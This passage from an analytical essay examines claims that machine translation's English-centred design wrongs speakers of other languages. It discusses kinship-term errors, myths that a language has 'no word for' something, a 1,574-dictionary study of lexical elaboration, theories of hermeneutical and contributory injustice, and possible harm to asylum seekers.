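Khanna and Li attribute the dominance of English in AI to power, including the lasting effects of colonial rule, rather than to technical necessity. They contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little digital text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of it. They find that the languages with the largest shortfall online are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas.

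This pattern fits their explanation, but also one based on present-day income, schooling and internet access. Colonial history may partly explain those differences too, so the two explanations overlap. Either way, a shortage of Javanese text doesn't explain why a system picks the wrong word for "brother" in Japanese.

### Speakers who are hardly marginalised

The best-known errors affect Hungarian, Japanese and Korean as well as Mongolian. Japan and South Korea are rich countries with large technology industries, and Hungarian is an official language of the European Union. One error in a sentence about a brother would be a strange reason to describe speakers of these three languages as victims of neglect.

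Bella and colleagues call unbiasedness a deceptive goal and say a bias needs addressing when, for example, it affects people who are already vulnerable or underrepresented. But they identify the affected group as the speakers of a given language, whatever their wealth or status. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a surgeon in Tokyo doesn't become vulnerable by speaking a language that Google Translate handles badly.

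Their best reply is that the same fault can matter much more in one language than in another. A Japanese speaker who gets a poor translation can try a model built for Japanese or hire one of many professional translators, while a Banjarese speaker may have neither option. So the Hungarian and Japanese examples help show how the error arises but are poor examples of injustice. To show that Banjarese speakers are worse off, researchers would need to find out what people use the software for and what they can do when it fails.

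### Claims that a language has "no word for" something

Bella and colleagues also argue that different ways of naming relatives reveal differences in family structure and social organisation. In Kaxinawa, an Amazonian language, for example, *siu'i* is a broad kinship term for people already known to the speaker's community, and it implies a possible blood relation.

Inferring what a culture values from its vocabulary is reasonable where other evidence supports it, as with Dravidian terms that separate cousins a person may marry from cousins who count as siblings. The inference is less convincing in general. Hungarian has separate words for elder and younger brothers and German does not, but Hungarian families aren't obviously more concerned with seniority than Austrian ones.

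People have long drawn bad conclusions from missing words. *No words, or too many*, a 2009 post on the linguists' blog Language Log, quotes an 1864 essay written under the name Philalethes. The essay cites the lack of a Chinese word for "brother" as a sign that "savage tribes" could barely think in abstractions. Papers that praise linguistic diversity now mention the same gap.

In 1893 the philosopher Herbert Spencer criticized the vocabulary of "inferior races" both for lacking general words and for lacking distinctions. He complained that some had words for particular trees but none for "tree", and that others used a single word for the sun and the moon. Mark Liberman notes in a comment on his own post that a Chinese critic could have called English crude for failing to distinguish older brothers from younger ones.

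Some claims of this kind are false. For more than a century, writers repeated that Romani, the language of the Roma, had no words for "duty" or "possession". The linguist Ian Hancock traced the claim through a criminologist's book, a magazine and a novel, and pointed out that Romani has many words for both. Apparently none of those writers had consulted a Romani dictionary or asked a speaker. One introduction from 1983 used the claim to help explain why people had persecuted the Roma.

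Language Log's *'No word for X' archive* lists more than 60 posts about claims that a language lacks a word for something. One such claim is that Tibetan has no word for a mountain summit. Language Log's *Wade Davis has no word for "dubious linguistic claim"* quotes a reader's objection that English also needs two words for it. The joke is slightly unfair, since *summit* alone is enough, but it illustrates how people often expect a single word from other languages while allowing themselves a phrase.

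Zwicky, in *No word for X*, suggests that "a word for" something should mean a fixed expression in ordinary use. This definition is close to the looser definition of lexicalisation and would eliminate many of these claims, while the strict definition allows more of them. Khishigsuren and colleagues mention that linguists who use the strict definition have counted "colour" as a gap in Warlpiri, an Australian language. This gap in vocabulary doesn't mean that Warlpiri speakers can't see or compare colours.

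This criticism doesn't refute the argument about software. Helm, Bella, Koch and Giunchiglia complain that a tool loses a distinction its users already make, not that English speakers can't understand a father's elder brother. But they sometimes move from claims about words to claims about ways of life. They write that the first hour of the Swahili, Arabic and Amharic day always follows sunrise, so that 7 a.m. shifts with the season, and that this adapts social life to the rhythm of the year. In fact, everyday Swahili time is a fixed six hours from Western time, and Arabic speakers today normally use Western time.

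### A test with 1,574 dictionaries

The opposite kind of claim is that if a language has an unusually large vocabulary for a subject, which is called lexical elaboration, its speakers must care about that subject. Language Log's *No word for integrity?* warns that such claims are usually unreliable too, though less certainly so. Temuulen Khishigsuren, who led the 2022 kinship study, and three colleagues tested them on a large scale in *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025).

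The researchers gathered 1,574 bilingual dictionaries that translate between English and 616 other languages. Many were under copyright, so the researchers could use only counts of how often each English word appeared. They then measured how much of each dictionary a concept took up.

Suppose, in a simplified, invented example, that *snow* appears 300 times in one language's dictionary of 100,000 words and 1,000 times in another's of one million. The shares are 0.3 and 0.1 percent, so by this measure the first language has the more elaborate snow vocabulary, even though the word appears less often in its dictionary. Using shares keeps languages with huge dictionaries from scoring highest on every subject.

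The method supported 147 (90 percent) of the 163 claims the team had collected from earlier writing. One was the notorious claim that Inuit languages have many words for snow. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* says that the anthropologist Franz Boas reported four Inuit words for snow in the 1880s, and that by 1984 a *New York Times* editorial put the number at 100. Part of the later argument was about what counts as a word. Language Log's *Linguistic relativity* explains that Inuit languages have about as many roots for snow as English but can build many more single words from them.

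Eastern Canadian Inuktitut ranked first for snow among all 616 languages. *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?* (Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the Inuktitut dictionary, such as *apingaut*, "first snow fall", and *kikalukpok*, "noisy walking on hard snow". Japanese and Scots were also in the top 20. Inuktitut's way of building long words can't easily explain its ranking, because it should add entries on other subjects too, leaving snow's share of the dictionary much the same.

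Several southern African languages scored high for rain even though the region isn't especially wet, probably because people there talk about rain when they need it. Rapture ranks high in Portuguese and agony in Hindi, and Charles Kemp, the senior author, told Scientific American that perhaps nobody knows why.

The counts are also rough. An English word might appear in an example sentence rather than a definition, and the top concepts for Plautdietsch, a form of Low German, included "of", "the" and "and". Some of the dictionaries are centuries old and may record what missionaries and traders wanted to know. Kemp and colleagues call the results, at best, a crude reflection of the cultures involved and warn against using them to support stereotypes.

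The study has two further limits as evidence for the argument about software. First, the researchers excluded words such as *father* and *woman* to reduce the effect of example sentences, so the study isn't much help with family terms. Khalilia and colleagues stress that kinship vocabularies differ in how they divide up relatives, which a count of words can't show. Second, all the dictionaries translated words into English, so the study could only look for concepts that have an English name. Bella and colleagues criticise the same design in multilingual databases. It was a practical choice here too, since comparable dictionaries into Swahili or Malayalam would have been far harder to find.

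In *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues (2025) examined more than a thousand concepts across hundreds of languages and found that concepts people mention often are more likely to have their own word. For instance, more languages have a word for "child" than for "parent". The study is decent evidence that vocabulary often reflects what people talk about, probably because a single word is quicker than a phrase, which matters most for things people mention often.

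In *tendencies of lexification*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, Haspelmath (2025) connects this with an older law, proposed by Witold Mańczak, that speakers make finer distinctions among the things they mention most. For example, according to *Words for snow revisited* (2016), Hawaiian, which is spoken in a warm place, uses one word for both snow and ice, while English has two.

These findings weaken the contrast between frequency and culture, because what people often talk about is part of their culture. But word frequency reflects the speakers' culture, not the developers'. If *ani* is more common than *otōto*, the difference may reflect how Japanese speakers talk, but it isn't evidence of what engineers in California value.

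### Whether speakers adapt to the software

The claim that speakers have to adapt is plausible, but the tests of kinship, food and dates examined translations and model output, not how users changed their writing.

People can adapt only if they notice the problem. A French speaker may write exactly what she means, without simplifying anything, and never find out that her Italian reader saw *cousine* translated as a male cousin.

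English speakers may also need to adapt, even though theirs is supposedly the privileged language. Adding one word, to write *my younger brother* instead of *my brother*, gives a translation system the detail it needs for Japanese or Korean.

The claim is most likely to hold for bilingual people who use a tool every day and know how it tends to translate. A Farsi speaker might write "my mother's brother" instead of *daei* so that the English is correct. An experiment could ask Farsi speakers to send messages through a translator, show half of them the translation the reader will see, and count how many in each group stop using *daei* and *amoo*. This would be cheap to run and more useful than further argument about how to define bias.

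### Hermeneutical injustice

The argument's last step relies on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's (2006) concept of *hermeneutical injustice*. *Hermeneutical* means to do with interpretation. People suffer this injustice when unequal power has left gaps in a society's shared concepts, so that others, and sometimes they themselves, can't properly understand their experience.

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly made sexual advances. The term *sexual harassment* was not yet in use. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she gave "personal reasons" for leaving, and officials turned her down.

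A case counts as hermeneutical injustice only if three things are true. Someone has an interest in making an important part of her social life understood. A gap in the shared concepts makes that harder. The gap exists at least partly because people like her have had too little say in forming those concepts, which Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet described may also struggle to be understood, but that is normally bad luck, not injustice.

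An injustice does not require anyone to intend the harm or be individually to blame, which helps the argument that software errors can be unjust. Bella and colleagues say the technical preference for some languages is usually involuntary.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes hermeneutical injustice as a disadvantage in understanding one's own social experiences. The rice error doesn't fit that description, because Swahili speakers already have a word for cooked rice and understand it. John Beverley's *Speak No Evil*, which also draws on Fricker's later work, describes people who can't make harmful experiences intelligible "to themselves or others". This wording could include a Farsi speaker who knows exactly which uncle she means but can't convey the distinction to an English reader.

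Even then, an ordinary mistranslation is a weak example of injustice. English speakers can say *mother's brother*, so both sides have the concept and the software fails to convey it, as a bad telephone line could. Most of the errors are also too minor to compare with Wood's experience. Confusing raw rice with cooked rice hides nothing important about anyone's life, but confusing a cousin one may marry with a cousin who counts as a sibling might hide something important.

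The multilingual database is a better candidate for injustice, because its list of meanings works as a small stock of shared concepts. If the list includes only meanings that English has words for, and Swahili speakers had little part in choosing them, then it has a gap caused by something like marginalisation. It is still uncertain whether anything important depends on the database.

Fricker's account can also cover Hungarian speakers. She distinguishes systematic injustice, which follows people through many parts of life, from incidental injustice, which can happen to someone otherwise privileged. Her example of incidental injustice is an educated man in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* whose partner and the police don't take him seriously when he says he is being stalked. Hungarian speakers can therefore suffer an injustice despite their comfortable position, but it is unlikely to be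 systematic.

### When people have the concept and others won't use it

Later philosophers paid more attention to groups that have good concepts of their own. In 2012 Gaile Pohlhaus described *willful hermeneutical ignorance*, in which people in a dominant position dismiss concepts that a marginalised group has developed, and so go on misunderstanding the world. The dismissal may be a habit rather than a conscious decision.

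Kristie Dotson, also writing in 2012, called the resulting wrong *contributory injustice*. It occurs when someone keeps using prejudiced concepts although better ones are available, which prevents members of the marginalised group from contributing what they know. Dotson had earlier described *testimonial smothering*, in which speakers limit what they say because their audience seems unable or unwilling to understand it.

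| Account | Who already has the concept | When the Swahili rice words would be a case |
|---|---|---|
| Hermeneutical injustice (Fricker) | in the best-known cases, hardly anyone | Swahili speakers had too little say in a shared database, and something important depends on it |
| Willful hermeneutical ignorance (Pohlhaus) | the marginalised group | developers dismiss the Swahili distinction |
| Contributory injustice (Dotson) | the marginalised group | developers keep an English list of meanings although a better one is available |
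| Testimonial smothering (Dotson) | the speaker | a speaker stops mentioning whether rice is cooked because the tool can't handle it |

Pohlhaus's and Dotson's accounts fit this case better than Fricker's original example does, because the word *wali* exists and the problem is that someone else's system leaves it out. But their accounts apply only if the people responsible are dismissing what others know. A developer who has never heard of *wali* is ignorant in the ordinary sense, and one who knows the word but can't afford to rebuild a database isn't dismissing anyone.

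The case gets stronger as remedies become available. Bentivogli and colleagues published a way to record lexical gaps in 2000, and newer databases have been built without English at their centre. A well-funded organisation that knows this and still assigns *mchele* (raw rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) to one English meaning comes fairly close to Dotson's description. On the published evidence, Google Translate's error with *brother* does not, because nobody outside Google knows what its developers had considered or rejected.

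The idea of testimonial smothering almost exactly matches the claim that speakers adapt to the software, so it has the same weakness. Nobody seems to have counted how often speakers adapt.

### Evidence of actual harm

An error can be unfair even if no one loses a job or is refused a visa because of it. Helm, Bella, Koch and Giunchiglia concentrate on representational harm, in which a technology misrepresents people or their language. They also say that the worst cases damage people's lives, citing a 2023 *Guardian* report on translation apps and asylum applications, but they don't connect the report to a missing word for a relative, a school or a date.

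Khanna and Li warn that machine translation may put asylum seekers' lives at risk, but they give no individual case. They are mainly concerned with languages that the systems barely handle.

They also argue that a system which processes Swahili less well than English treats Swahili speakers as less reliable. That stretches the idea of testimonial injustice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a hearer giving someone too little credibility because of prejudice. Translation software doesn't decide whether to believe anyone, but a bad translation can make readers think an honest person is lying.

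This has apparently happened with a different kind of error. *Rest of World*, a technology news site, reported in 2023 that a US court had rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match her interviews. She had said she went through one event alone, but an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. Pashto has words for both, so the error was not caused by a missing word.

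Kinship terms could cause the same trouble. An applicant might tell an interviewer that soldiers took his younger brother, while a translated letter from his family mentions an elder brother. An official who didn't know about the translation problem could easily conclude that somebody had invented the story.

Errors in dates could do more harm. Suppose a boy's Ethiopian papers give his birth year as 2003, which runs from September 2010 to September 2011 in the Gregorian calendar. In December 2026 he is 15 or 16, but anyone who copies the year unchanged will think he is about 23 and may treat him as an adult. That would be a serious injustice. But the error involves no missing word, and a clerk working without software could make it too.

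These two examples are invented, and the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that such errors are harmless. An applicant who can't read English won't notice that the translation puts her uncle on the wrong side of the family, and a refusal letter may mention only "inconsistencies". Lawyers who represent Farsi or Amharic speakers are best placed to find real cases, because they can compare the original statement with the translation that the official read.
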